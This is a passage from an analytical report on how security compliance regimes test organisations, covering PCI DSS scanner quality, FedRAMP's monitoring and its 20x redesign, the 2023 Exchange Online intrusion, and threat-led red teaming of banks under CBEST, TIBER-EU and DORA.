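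These figures come from a small group of organisations. Verizon does not give the number, but the main percentages fit 63 in 2023 and 34 in 2022, so 47.6% would be 30 of 63. The fall in full compliance with Requirement 11, from 52.9% in 2022, could easily be chance, but its ten years in last place are much harder to explain by chance. Verizon says that it doesn't know what share of the world's assessments it covers, that some bias is certain, and that the 2021 results are too thin to rely on. The data come from six assessment firms, including Verizon, all of which stand to gain if companies believe that compliance lapses without regular help. The series covers only interim results, so it does not show how many organisations caught up in time for the real assessment.

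Compliance rates help to test the industry's defence of the standard. Suppose that compliance offered no protection, so that attackers breached compliant and non-compliant companies equally often. With 14.3% of companies fully compliant, as in 2023, ten breached companies in a row would all be non-compliant about 21% of the time, so such a record would prove very little. At the 2016 rate of 55.4%, the chance would be about 1 in 3,200, and the same record would be real evidence for the standard. But the second calculation assumes that investigators are no stricter after a breach than assessors are in a routine assessment, which is unlikely.

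All of these results concern versions of the standard before 4.0. The Council retired the last of those versions, 3.2.1, in March 2024. Verizon said it was too early to tell whether version 4.0 would do better.

### A shop with 35 planted flaws

A company can run every scan on time and still learn little if the scans are poor. Rahaman and colleagues tested the quality of scans in 2019 by building an online shop and trying to get it certified. They built it on OpenCart, a free program that merchants use, connected it to a dummy payment service and planted 35 flaws. An outside scan could not detect six of these, such as unencrypted card numbers in the database. The other 29 were within the scanners' scope, and the Council's scanning guidelines required a merchant to fix 26 of them before it could pass.

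They then used six commercial scanning services, four from the Council's approved list and two that sold similar scans without approval. Each service first scanned the shop with every flaw in place. The researchers repaired only what that service required, ordered another scan, and recorded which flaws remained once the shop passed.

| Service | Approved by the Council | Price | Flaws detected, out of 29 | Flaws remaining when certified |
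|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 1 | Yes | $2,995 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |
| Scanner 4 | Yes | $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |

All six scanners certified a shop that still had serious flaws. None detected that it sent login details over an unencrypted connection. All six found that its database was open to the internet, an automatic failure under the guidelines, but only Scanners 2 and 5 required a fix.

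The paper's abstract says that none of the six services fully complied with the guidelines, but its introduction and results say that five broke them. The results support five, since that many services issued certificates despite detecting flaws that should have meant automatic failure. Scanner 2 required repairs for everything it detected, but it missed eight flaws that the guidelines class as mandatory repairs, which may be why the abstract counts it as noncompliant. Another repair happened to remove one of the eight, so seven remained when the shop passed.

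The two kinds of failure have different causes, and missing a flaw is partly a limit of the technology. No service detected either of the two SQL injection flaws, the kind that had let attackers into Heartland more than a decade earlier. The services had tried, sending between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests each, according to the shop's logs. Of four general-purpose website scanners, three found neither flaw and one found only one. Repeating such a scan every quarter would not help. A human tester might well find the flaws, but most small merchants are not required to hire one.

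A scanning service that certifies a site despite a flaw it has detected is choosing to be lenient, and the market may reward that choice. Merchants who only want a certificate can save on repairs by picking a lenient service. Strict services are hard to identify, even for merchants who want security, because some vendors' terms forbid customers to publish comparisons. The paper does not name the six scanners for the same reason. Price was also a poor guide, since Scanner 4 ran on Scanner 1's infrastructure and gave the same results for a sixth of the price.

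Six services are a small sample of a market that then had 97 approved vendors, and the four approved ones used only three independent scanning systems. To find out whether real shops had similar problems, the researchers wrote a scanner gentle enough to use on live websites. It checked for 17 of the 29 flaws. Of 1,203 sites that took card payments, 94% had at least one of these flaws, and 86% had at least one for which they should have lost their certificate.

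The 86% figure depends heavily on one violation. The most common serious violation, found on 63% of sites, was loading a script from another company's server without checking that nobody had altered it. This is dangerous only if someone alters the script. The published totals imply that between 43% and 66% of sites had another serious violation. They included 169 sites that did not redirect visitors to an encrypted connection and 59 whose database port was open to the internet. The researchers assumed that most of the sites had passed their scans, since banks demand it, but they could not confirm this, and some banks may not have read the reports.

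The rules have changed since then. Version 4.0, published in March 2022, introduced 64 new requirements, 51 of which became mandatory only after 31 March 2025, according to *Latest Insights from the PCI Security Standards Council* (Bloomfield, 2025). Internal scanners must now log in to the machines they examine wherever possible, which lets them detect flaws that are invisible from outside. Merchants that leave all card handling to another company now need external scans too. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Resource Guide Vulnerability Scans and Approved Scanning Vendors* explains that an attacker who controls such a merchant's website could tamper with its link to the payment page. These changes add scans and improve the internal ones, but they do not make external scanners better at detecting SQL injection or give vendors a reason to fail their own customers.

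### Theft in the customer's browser

The unchecked scripts turned out to be a security risk. A modern payment page loads small programs from several other companies, for example to measure advertising or run a chat window, and they all run in the customer's browser. An attacker who alters one can use it to record keystrokes or add fake form fields, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's slides *The Verizon 2024 Payment Security Report* (2024). The card number then goes straight from the browser to the thief. The merchant's servers may never hold it, and a penetration test of those servers could find nothing wrong.

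According to an appendix to Verizon's report, roughly 7,000 large merchants' websites contain about 130,000 such scripts, some 52,000 of them on payment pages. The marketing chief of a company that sells protection against malicious scripts wrote the appendix, so its alarmed tone should be treated with some caution. But other counts also give cause for concern. The security firm Recorded Future found 9,290 online shops that had infections of this kind at some point in 2022.

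Yearly testing suits this threat badly, because another company can change its script the day after the test. Since 31 March 2025, the standard has therefore required merchants, in addition to yearly testing, to keep a list of the scripts on their payment pages and to authorise and justify each one. They must also run a mechanism that compares the page received by the customer's browser with an earlier version and alerts staff to unauthorised changes. It must run at least weekly, or at another interval that the merchant justifies in a risk analysis.

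Even weekly checks can leave time for a large theft. According to Verizon's report, one attack on an airline in 2018 affected 380,000 transactions. The airline was British Airways, and the theft lasted about two weeks. A weekly check that never missed a change would detect an altered script after three and a half days on average. At the British Airways rate, the thieves would have captured close to 90,000 transactions by then. Weekly checks are still far better than yearly tests, but a busy site has good reason to check every few minutes.

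The smallest merchants can avoid both controls. In January 2025, two months before the deadline, the Council removed the controls from the questionnaire for merchants that outsource all their card handling. These merchants must instead confirm that their site is not susceptible to attacks from scripts. Some will get that assurance from their payment provider or install the controls anyway. Others will probably confirm it without checking, and because no assessor visits, their bank has little chance of finding out.

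The PCI Security Standards Council has started work on the next version of the standard. Its *Request for Comments PCI Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) v4.0.1* invited feedback from 3 June to 20 July 2026, including ideas on how the standard could support AI. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to download the document for review.

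## From 2011: continuous monitoring of cloud services for the US government

The payment card industry's yearly tests went out of date quickly, and the US government had faced the same problem with its own computer systems years earlier. Its budget office required agencies to review and reauthorise their systems at least every three years, which produced a lot of paperwork. In 2010 Vivek Kundra, the federal chief information officer, told Congress that the State Department had spent $133 million in six years on 95,000 pages of security documents for about 150 systems. Much of that material would have been out of date long before the next review.

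Cloud computing threatened to make this worse, because each agency that wanted to use a company's service vetted it separately. In 2011 the Obama administration told agencies to prefer cloud services where a secure and cost-effective one existed, and created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) to set common requirements. According to ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, the principle was "do once, use many times". One review would serve every agency, and the provider would supply new evidence each month.

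### The original monthly cycle

To enter the programme, a provider writes a security plan explaining how it meets each applicable safeguard in NIST's catalogue. More than 300 apply to a typical service. An assessor tests whether the plan is accurate. A government agency then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and FedRAMP's staff review the documents so that other agencies can rely on them.

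The monitoring starts after that. FedRAMP's *RFC-0026 Clarifying CA-7 Continuous Monitoring Expectations for Rev5 Providers*, a 2026 proposal, describes the traditional cycle. At least once a month, the provider shares vulnerability scans of its operating systems, databases, web applications and configurations, along with an updated list of open weaknesses and planned repairs. At least once a year, it also shares scans by an independent assessor.

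Unlike the card standard, the traditional cycle sets repair deadlines in days. According to the compliance software company RegScale, providers have 30 days to repair a high-risk weakness, 90 for a moderate one and 180 for a low one. They can ask for exceptions, for example when a repair would break the service.

The yearly assessment includes a penetration test. FedRAMP's 2022 guidance for these tests lists six attack paths: phishing the provider's staff, attacking the service from the internet, using a customer's account to reach the provider's management systems, using a customer's account to reach another customer's data, attacking through mobile apps, and attacking through software installed on customers' machines. Because FedRAMP sets the paths, a provider cannot quietly leave out the one it fears most. In 2023 FedRAMP added a red team exercise for services that handle moderately or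 highly sensitive data.

For the rest of the year, monitoring consists mostly of scanning. A provider delivers at least 12 sets of scans for every penetration test.

As in the payment card industry, the company under assessment hires and pays its assessor. ProPublica reported that Microsoft used one firm, Kratos, both to guide it through its initial authorisations and to carry out the yearly assessments afterwards. Kratos described its job as determining "if security controls are documented accurately", which is narrower than determining whether an attacker could get in. Concern about the conflict of interest has led FedRAMP to encourage assessors to tell its staff in confidence what they would not write in a report. The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, denies that the arrangement creates an inherent conflict for auditors who meet professional standards, but the use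 of a confidential channel suggests that the reports are not always complete.

### Whether agencies read the evidence

Monthly evidence is useful only if somebody reads it, and auditors have repeatedly found gaps in agencies' oversight. According to ProPublica, GAO found around 2020 that agencies' reviews of cloud services were sometimes poor, and FedRAMP had authorised many of the services despite missing details. In 2023 GAO examined 15 cloud systems at four departments, which had plans for continuous monitoring but did not always carry them out. That year, the Defense Department's inspector general found that officials had authorised systems running on commercial clouds without reviewing all the required documents about the risks.

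These audits covered small, selected samples, so they do not show how common the problem is across the government. The programme's design probably makes the problem common, though, because when 30 agencies share one provider's scans, each can assume that another has read them.

For some services, a board of chief information officers from three departments used to review monitoring reports on behalf of all agencies. A White House memorandum abolished that arrangement in July 2024, and FedRAMP later acknowledged that the requirements had changed "unexpectedly and abruptly". Mondaq's *FedRAMP announces new approach to assessing security of cloud services providers* reports that FedRAMP's own office also planned to stop its centralised monitoring after March 2025. Both changes left more of the review to the agencies, which auditors had already criticised for reviewing too little.

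### The 2023 Exchange Online intrusion

In May and June 2023, attackers linked to the Chinese government read email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The most detailed account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major incidents for the US government.

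When someone logs in to Microsoft's web email, an identity system issues a token, a piece of data that proves who the user is, and signs it with a secret key. The attackers had obtained a signing key from 2016, so they could make their own tokens. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but postponed this. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a second flaw, business and government mailboxes also accepted tokens signed with it. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, and nine months later it still did not know how or when the attackers had got the key.

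FedRAMP had authorised the government email service that the attackers entered. Monthly scans would almost certainly have missed the problem, because public databases of known flaws do not list an overdue key or a mistake in a company's private login code. A penetration tester could easily have missed it too, since exploiting the mistake required a signing key. But if Microsoft had given testers a consumer key, like the "leg-up" in a European threat-led test, they could have checked whether government mailboxes accepted tokens signed with it.

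The State Department detected the intrusion, which Microsoft had also missed. On 15 June the department's security staff noticed unusual access to its mail systems, and the next day they saw several warnings from an alert they had written and nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert used a log of who had opened which messages. Microsoft supplied that log only with a more expensive licence, so customers without it could not have set up the same alert. The alert had given false alarms before, but the department investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft that same day. By then the attackers had been inside some mailboxes for weeks.

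The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable, that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate", and that other cloud providers had safeguards that Microsoft lacked. It recommended that the government update FedRAMP and create a way to order special reviews of authorised services after especially serious events. The intrusion is strong evidence that a provider could meet the monthly requirements while the system protecting every mailbox had a serious weakness, although we can't infer from a single intrusion how many others the monitoring prevented.

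### Authorising a service that reviewers could not assess

ProPublica's March 2026 investigation was about another Microsoft product, Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), which holds some of the government's most sensitive unclassified data. The Justice Department approved GCC High in early 2020 and began using it, and FedRAMP started its review that April.

The reviewers asked for diagrams of how data moved through the service and where it was encrypted. This was an ordinary request, since FedRAMP's guidance requires assessors to validate the encryption of every data flow. Former reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely provided such detail, but that Microsoft's answers never met the standard, even for its email service alone. Two assessors hired by Microsoft, Coalfire and Kratos, reportedly told FedRAMP in private that they could not get complete information either.

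FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023, after 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions. Microsoft and the Justice Department objected, and in 2024 a new director restarted it. The second team got through only two of the many services in the product. It reported fundamental problems, including problems with vulnerability scanning and timely repairs, and a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks. The reason given in an internal summary was that refusing would affect the agencies already using GCC High.

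Microsoft disputes much of this. One of its officials told ProPublica that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, so "there was always something missing". The company said it had never received the second team's harsh assessment. In *Built on Trust*, Lorimer (2026), the Microsoft vice president responsible for the product, called the reporting flawed and the review comprehensive. He added that authorisations routinely come with a list of items still to be fixed under continued oversight. Kratos denied that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and said Microsoft had submitted every required diagram.

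The General Services Administration did not answer ProPublica's written questions about GCC High. It said that FedRAMP had strengthened its oversight since 2020, and that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves. That description is hard to reconcile with the 2024 memorandum, which called for rigorous reviews by an expert programme. It also relies heavily on agencies that often lack the staff to do such reviews.

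The reviewers complained that they couldn't tell whether GCC High was secure, and none of this proves that it wasn't. The more general problem is that agencies could deploy the product during the review, so by the end FedRAMP could no longer refuse it without disrupting the government. When exclusion is the only real penalty, a mandate has little force against a supplier that its customers can't do without.

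### The redesign of 2024 to 2026

In its July 2024 memorandum, the White House budget office told FedRAMP to become faster, more rigorous and more automated. In March 2025, under a new administration, FedRAMP announced a new route to authorisation called 20x, which it said was meant to replace "onerous paperwork-based traditional review" with a process built for automation (FedRAMP, 2025). A first pilot that year accepted low-sensitivity services, and a second, for moderately sensitive services, had finished by April 2026.

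Automation was also close to a necessity, because FedRAMP had too few staff to read hundreds of long security plans with much care. ProPublica reported that cuts by the Trump administration had left it with about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. People who had worked there said it had become little more than a rubber stamp.

FedRAMP published its Consolidated Rules on 24 June 2026. Aprio's *A Guide for Certified Cloud Service Providers CSPs Rev5 to FedRAMP 20x* (2026) says they cover both 20x and the older route, called Rev5 after the fifth revision of NIST's catalogue. The rules renamed authorisations "certifications" and sorted them into four classes. Class A is a new entry level, and Classes B, C and D roughly match the old low, moderate and high levels. According to its page for sponsoring agencies, FedRAMP will stop taking applications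 for the older agency-sponsored route on 11 June 2027.

The main change under 20x is that providers report on "Key Security Indicators", security outcomes they should be able to measure, instead of describing their safeguards in writing. One indicator covers phishing-resistant logins, such as those using a hardware key that a fake website can't copy.

Under the older route, the security plan might include a page saying that all administrators use hardware keys. An assessor would read the page, interview someone, check the settings of a few accounts and save some screenshots. Under 20x, the provider can instead write a program that checks every account in the login system and counts those that still work with only a password. The result might be 3 accounts out of 4,212, with a timestamp. The provider can easily repeat the check every night, so if someone creates an account without a hardware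 key in March, the next check can find it months before the autumn assessment.

Such a program can confirm that every account has a hardware key, but not that the help desk would refuse to reset one for a caller pretending to be a stranded executive. It would also miss a bug in a file-sharing feature that lets one customer open another's documents, unless somebody had already thought of that bug and written a check for it. Finding these weaknesses usually takes a person or an AI agent trying to misuse the service.

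FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) lists nine suitable ways to detect weaknesses, including penetration testing and bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws), and allows others. The detection rule does not specify how often a human must attack the system. For Class A, the independent assessment follows whichever other security framework the provider already uses, so the amount of adversarial testing depends on that framework.

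### Repair deadlines under the new rules

The older deadlines depended mainly on how severe a flaw was in general. The new ones also depend on whether attackers could reach the flaw from the internet, whether they could probably exploit it, and how much harm this would do to agencies. The recommended deadlines for Class A, counted from the day the provider evaluates the flaw, are as follows.

| Potential harm to agencies | Probably exploitable and reachable from the internet | Probably exploitable but not reachable from the internet | Probably not exploitable |
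|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (highest) | 4 days | 8 days | 32 days |
| 4 | 8 days | 32 days | 64 days |
| 3 | 32 days | 64 days | 192 days |
| 2 | 96 days | 160 days | 192 days |

For the most dangerous flaws, this is a large improvement. With monthly scans and 30 days for repair, a flaw that scanners reliably detect stays open for about 45 days on average if the provider uses all the time allowed. Class A providers should check representative samples of their machines every 14 days, so a flaw present in those samples would stay open for about 11 days, plus evaluation time.

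Some of the new deadlines are longer than the old ones. A flaw with a harm rating of 3 that is probably not exploitable can wait 192 days, longer than the older rules allowed even for low-risk weaknesses. This is sensible if the ratings are right, because engineers can spend their time on the flaws that attackers are likely to use. But the provider does the rating, and a lenient judgement about exploitability can extend a deadline from four days to 32. The deadlines are also for reducing the potential harm, which may mean a partial fix first and a full repair later.

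Flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting get stricter treatment. Providers must repair them on the timetable set by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which directs the security of civilian agencies, unless there is a valid technical reason not to. Unless providers have evidence to the contrary, they must also assume that attackers can automate an exploit.

CISA also sped up the transition. FedRAMP had planned to make the new vulnerability rules mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. After CISA issued a directive on 10 June 2026 telling agencies to prioritise repairs by risk, FedRAMP (2026) called monthly scanning "insufficient" and brought the date forward to 7 December 2026. Providers that are not ready can keep their certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective plan, which FedRAMP will report to all agencies. FedRAMP says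 it will revoke their certification after that date.

Most of the other new rules, including those on scope, incident reports and independent assessment, apply to existing certifications from 1 January 2027. Under FedRAMP's table of dates, each provider has a grace period that ends with the first independent assessment it starts after that day, so the rules will not fully apply to some providers until late 2027. From January, the yearly assessment under 20x must also cover every Key Security Indicator, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026).

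### Testing whether providers answer urgent messages

In September 2025, FedRAMP tried to warn every provider about attacks on Cisco network equipment and found it couldn't reach many of them. Its proposal for a new rule that month described neglected contact details and inboxes that could be reached only by registering on a customer portal. These providers were supposed to be under continuous monitoring, but nobody had checked whether they would answer an emergency message.

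Since January 2026, every provider has had to maintain a "FedRAMP Security Inbox", which FedRAMP tests each quarter by sending a message that requires a reply. The first test, in March, went to 635 services. FedRAMP's *Testing Readiness* (2026) reports that 80% replied and that 93% of those met the deadline, so about 74% of all services replied on time. Services at the high level had the highest reply rate, 88%. FedRAMP concluded that the inbox was "working as intended", which seems generous given that one service in five did not reply.

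By July the grace period had ended, and a provider that failed to reply risked losing its certification. This time 652 services replied, or about 99%, and ten did not, according to FedRAMP (2026). FedRAMP named the ten, which included products from Accenture Federal Services and the security company Forcepoint, and gave their providers until 4 August to submit a corrective plan or face revocation. It did not name the providers that replied late.

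The threat of revocation is the most likely reason for the improvement, although FedRAMP also sent silent providers four more emails and asked their government customers to help. The test was also fairly easy. Providers had a week to reply in July, whereas FedRAMP's *Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems* (2026), a real emergency message sent in February, gave them less than two days to complete several actions and report back, so a provider could pass the test while responding too slowly for a real emergency.

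FedRAMP runs the inbox tests itself and counts the results, which is rare for the evidence it uses. The tests are not adversarial, though, and a company with a well-run inbox may still have terrible security. In the March test, FedRAMP also asked providers whether they had met a new requirement to publish guidance on secure settings, and 91% of those that replied said yes. That answer is much less informative because it is only the providers' word.

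The consequences also came unusually quickly. By contrast, under RFC-0026, the proposal on monthly reporting, a provider would lose its certification only after failing five times in a year to share its scans or hold its monthly meeting. FedRAMP opened its next inbox test on 3 December 2026 and is also using it to ask providers about their progress towards the new vulnerability rules.

### Who chooses the automated evidence

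FedRAMP's leaders argue that 20x will replace occasional assessments with constant assurance, according to Fed Gov Today's *FedRAMP 20x Is Recasting Compliance as Continuous Trust*. Some improvement is reasonable to expect. A program can check every account, while an assessor checks a sample, and a provider gains little from tidying up the week before an assessment if the checks run all year. The rules also treat an out-of-date description of a safeguard as a vulnerability the provider must repair. They strongly discourage running a separate process just for compliance reports, unless its data come straight from the teams that maintain the service.

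Critics worry that providers will instead compete to automate their reports without becoming more secure, according to Coalfire's *FedRAMP NTC-0014 new rules new expectations for cloud service providers*. Coalfire sells assessments, so it has a commercial interest in how much of the work stays with humans, but the concern is reasonable. The provider identifies which systems are in scope, writes the program that checks them and rates the flaws that the program finds. If the provider forgets a group of test accounts, the program can report a perfect score every night without checking them. The old paperwork could be wrong in the same way, but people may trust a score that updates daily more than they should.

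Deliberate deception also remains possible. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee for allegedly hiding a cloud platform's deficiencies from assessors and telling others to conceal its true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Accenture faces no charges and says it reported the matter itself. Live data would make it harder to stage a demonstration, but someone who controls the program that collects the data can still choose what to leave out.

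The Exchange Online intrusion is a useful test of both positions. An automated check on the age of signing keys would have flagged the 2016 key every day after March 2021. Microsoft already knew that the key was overdue, but with the check, government customers could also have seen the problem and pressed for a repair. This would have worked only if Microsoft had counted a consumer key as part of its government service. The rules require providers to include anything likely to affect the security of government data, but before the intrusion nobody had realised that this key could open government mailboxes, and Microsoft had every reason to think it could not.

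Automated evidence therefore seems likely to reduce one kind of ritual testing, in which a provider describes safeguards that no longer exist. It helps much less with weaknesses the provider has not thought of or would prefer not to measure. FedRAMP could test the indicators the way researchers tested the payment industry's scanners. Someone would secretly plant a flaw, such as an administrator account protected only by a password, and time how long it takes to appear in the reports.

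It is too early to judge 20x by its results. FedRAMP announced the first full Class C certification on 2 November 2026. It went to Perplexity, an AI search company, after an assessment by 360 Advanced (2026). *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that there were also seven Class A certifications and about two dozen from the pilots, including one for OpenAI's ChatGPT, and that nearly 100 products had started the process. FedRAMP said that agencies were already using the pilot products widely but that it lacked the data to show this. To find out whether the new evidence means better security, FedRAMP would need the same attackers to test services certified under each route and compare how often they get in.

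## From 2014: simulated attacks on banks' live systems

Under FedRAMP's new rules, cloud providers write the programs that measure their own security. The Bank of England faced a similar problem after its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, called in June 2013 for work to test and improve core firms' resilience to cyberattack. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority first sent a questionnaire to the largest banks, payment systems, clearing houses and exchanges. In *Managing cyber risk*, a speech for the Bank, Gracie (2014) explained that the answers were self-assessments and that the Bank still needed to know how they compared with reality.

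In May 2014 the Bank therefore launched CBEST, a programme of threat-led penetration tests. Commercial testers run the tests using intelligence from government agencies and private companies. Participation was voluntary at first. *Cyber in context* (Gracie, 2015) reports that in July 2015 the committee recommended that core firms complete their tests and adopt action plans, and that supervisors make CBEST a regular part of their work. The Bank of England's 2024 guide for participants, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, says that a regulator can request a test as part of routine supervision or after an incident, and that firms can also ask for one.

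### From London to EU law

The Dutch central bank adapted the British model in 2016 as TIBER (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red-teaming). Hielkema and Kleijmeer, who described the first Dutch tests, write that other central banks wanted a consistent approach and that the European Central Bank (ECB) published a common framework, TIBER-EU, in May 2018. Sixteen central banks were using the method, according to *Rob Wassink DNB on cyber testing*, an interview by the Dutch insurers' association, Verbond van Verzekeraars.

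These tests were voluntary for most firms until 17 January 2025, when the EU's DORA took effect and required designated firms to undergo one at least every three years. The ECB updated TIBER-EU to match DORA, so firms can follow it to meet the requirement. In Denmark, for example, a test under the national version counts as the DORA test, according to Danmarks Nationalbank's *TIBER-DK/TLPT*. The ECB oversees the tests of banks it classifies as significant, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Cybersecurity ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025). National authorities oversee most of the others.

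The duty applies to systemically important banks, clearing houses, securities depositories, the largest trading venues and insurers, and payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. An authority can exempt any of these firms whose importance or risk does not justify a test, and it can add others.

DORA also requires firms to run "appropriate" tests every year on all systems that support critical functions, though a vulnerability scan can qualify. These yearly tests are necessary because three years is a long time between threat-led tests. If a threat-led test had a 50% chance of catching a particular flaw, the exposure formula for regular testing would give an average of 54 months before a test caught it.

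### One test from start to finish

When an authority notifies a large bank that a test is due, the European Commission's detailed rules give the bank three months to submit a project plan and six months to submit the scope, which its board must approve. The bank might choose instant payments as one of the critical functions to test. The testers then need "flags", which are specific objectives inside the systems, such as gaining the ability to release a payment. A small control team of bank staff manages the test. The bank's defenders do not know about it, unlike staff at a nuclear plant, who know when a mock attack is coming.

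An outside intelligence company studies the bank and its likely attackers, then proposes attack scenarios. The leader of the control team selects at least three. At most one may be based on a possible future threat instead of current intelligence, which helps the bank prepare for more than known threats.

The 12-week minimum for the attack is binding because it is in Article 11 of the regulation as well as in the preamble. The testers report to the control team and the authority's test managers at least weekly. If an employee notices something, the control team stops the alarm from escalating and proposes a way to continue in secret. If the attack threatens to damage data or disrupt services, the control team's leader can suspend it. As a last resort, and with the authority's approval, the testers and defenders can finish the test together. The weeks they work together count towards the minimum,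 so a bank can comply with fewer than 12 weeks of secret attack.

When the attack ends, the control team tells the defenders what happened. Within ten weeks, the testers and defenders replay it together. The testers might show when they copied an administrator's password, and the defenders would check what their alarms recorded then. They also explore weaknesses together, including routes the testers could not try during the attack. This partly makes up for the limited coverage of a red team exercise.

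Once the authority confirms that both sides' reports are complete, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a repair plan. For each finding, the plan must give the root cause, the staff or department responsible, the expected completion date and the risk of leaving the weakness in place. Naming who is responsible should prevent the delays seen under the TSA's old procedure, when an airport weakness could go months without anyone responsible for it. But the regulation sets no maximum time for repairs and does not require the testers to return. DORA leaves the bank to set up its own way of checking that it has dealt with every weakness. The card standard is stricter here because it requires a retest.

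Finally, the authority issues an attestation that the bank carried out the test according to the rules, so that authorities in other countries can accept the result. The attestation does not certify that the bank is secure. This is probably an advantage, because a bank can receive it even after a disastrous test and so has less reason to hire testers who will find nothing.

The British and Dutch programmes have handled test results differently. In CBEST, the regulator's team includes supervisors as well as cyber specialists, and it oversees the repairs. The Dutch test team is separate from supervision, and firms report their own results to their supervisor. The team's leader argued that firms share information only in a trusted environment. DORA keeps some of that separation during the test but requires the firm to send its repair plan to its supervisor afterwards.

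### Who may attack, and what it costs

The EU sets much more specific requirements for testers than the card industry does. An external team needs a manager with at least five years' experience in penetration testing and red teaming, and at least two more testers with two years each. Together they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments, and their company must supply five references and carry insurance. The intelligence company needs three references and its own experienced staff, who may not also work on the bank's defence. In exceptional circumstances, a bank can hire people who don't meet these requirements if it takes steps to reduce the resulting risks.

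A bank needs the authority's approval to use its own staff as testers. An internal team must have a leader and at least two other members, all of whom have worked for the bank or its technology affiliate for the past 12 months. The threat intelligence must still come from outside. These limits add to DORA's own restrictions on internal testers.

In Britain, a firm must hire testers and intelligence providers accredited for CBEST. It chooses and pays them itself, which creates the same conflict of interest as in the card industry. These providers may also become too familiar with the firm. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) strongly encourages firms to change providers between tests, and says regulators will ask firms that don't to explain why.

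Public cost figures are poor. BAUER GROUP's *RTS (EU) 2025/1190*, a guide by a company that is not subject to the tests, gives a typical budget of €150,000 to €500,000 and a duration of 9 to 14 months, without explaining where the figures come from. The duration is plausible, since the Bank of England reports an average of 9 to 12 months for CBEST. If the budget is also about right, a bank would spend an average of €50,000 to €167,000 a year over three years. That is a small sum for a systemically important bank but could be a serious burden for a small payments company.

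In 2024 the Dutch central bank introduced a lighter option, Advanced Red Teaming, which lets firms choose modules such as physical intrusion or crisis management. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, reports in its *Peer Review of the Netherlands* (2025) that about 50 firms could take such a test and that ten tests had taken place in 2025 by the time of the review. Some of the firms it was meant for were not yet ready even for this version.

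### What the Bank of England keeps finding

The Bank originally shared CBEST results only with the firms that took part, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023). Three yearly summaries are now public: the Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023), its *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) and the 2025 edition. Only the 2025 edition gives the number of tests, 13. The main weaknesses found were as follows.

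| Weakness | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak or badly stored passwords | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Accounts with more access than they need | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Insecurely configured systems | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Too little separation within the network | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Gaps in monitoring or logging | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Critical systems without multi-factor login | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
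| Staff who fall for phishing or similar tricks | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
| Failure to contain testers after detecting them | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |

Most of these problems are basic. In 2025 testers found passwords in spreadsheets and open file shares, and help desks that did little or nothing to check who was calling. The Bank counted 469 successful attack tactics that year, or about 36 per test. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* cited the 2024 results as a sign that basic gaps persist even in the world's most regulated institutions.

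It is harder to tell whether anything improved. The 2025 list of weaknesses no longer mentions multi-factor login, which could be progress, but the same document still advises firms to consider using it. The 2023 summary gave examples of good practice, including passwords that resisted cracking and defenders who expelled the testers before they reached important services. The later summaries give no such examples, so it is unclear whether good practice became more or less common.

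The clearest improvement is in threat intelligence. In 2023 and 2024, firms scored relatively poorly on intelligence operations, meaning how they collect, analyse and share information about attackers. In 2025, this was most firms' strongest area, and average scores in every area exceeded the firms' targets. But firms give themselves these scores, and the Bank created CBEST because it did not want to rely on self-assessment.

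### Why the same weaknesses recur

One explanation is that firms fix the flaw the testers used but not its cause. A bank might delete a spreadsheet of passwords without giving staff a more convenient place to keep them, and a new spreadsheet would appear within months. The Bank of England favours this explanation. In 2025 it warned that quick fixes often leave underlying weaknesses in place, and named poor records of equipment, weak control of accounts and inadequate oversight of suppliers as causes of recurring problems.

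The other explanation is that testers will always find the next weakest point. They have more than three months and need only one route to each flag, so even a much-improved bank will have a list of findings. Suppose a bank has 50,000 accounts and 1% have passwords an attacker could guess. If the bank cuts this to 0.1%, testers who try 5,000 accounts still have a better than 99% chance of getting into at least one. A yearly summary would list weak passwords both before and after the improvement, even though the bank had eliminated nine-tenths of them.

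The lists are therefore weak evidence that testing has failed. The bank is still at risk, though, because a criminal could try the same 5,000 accounts. The improvement would protect customers only if the bank also limited what an intruder could do with one stolen account, but poor separation within networks is another weakness that appears every year.

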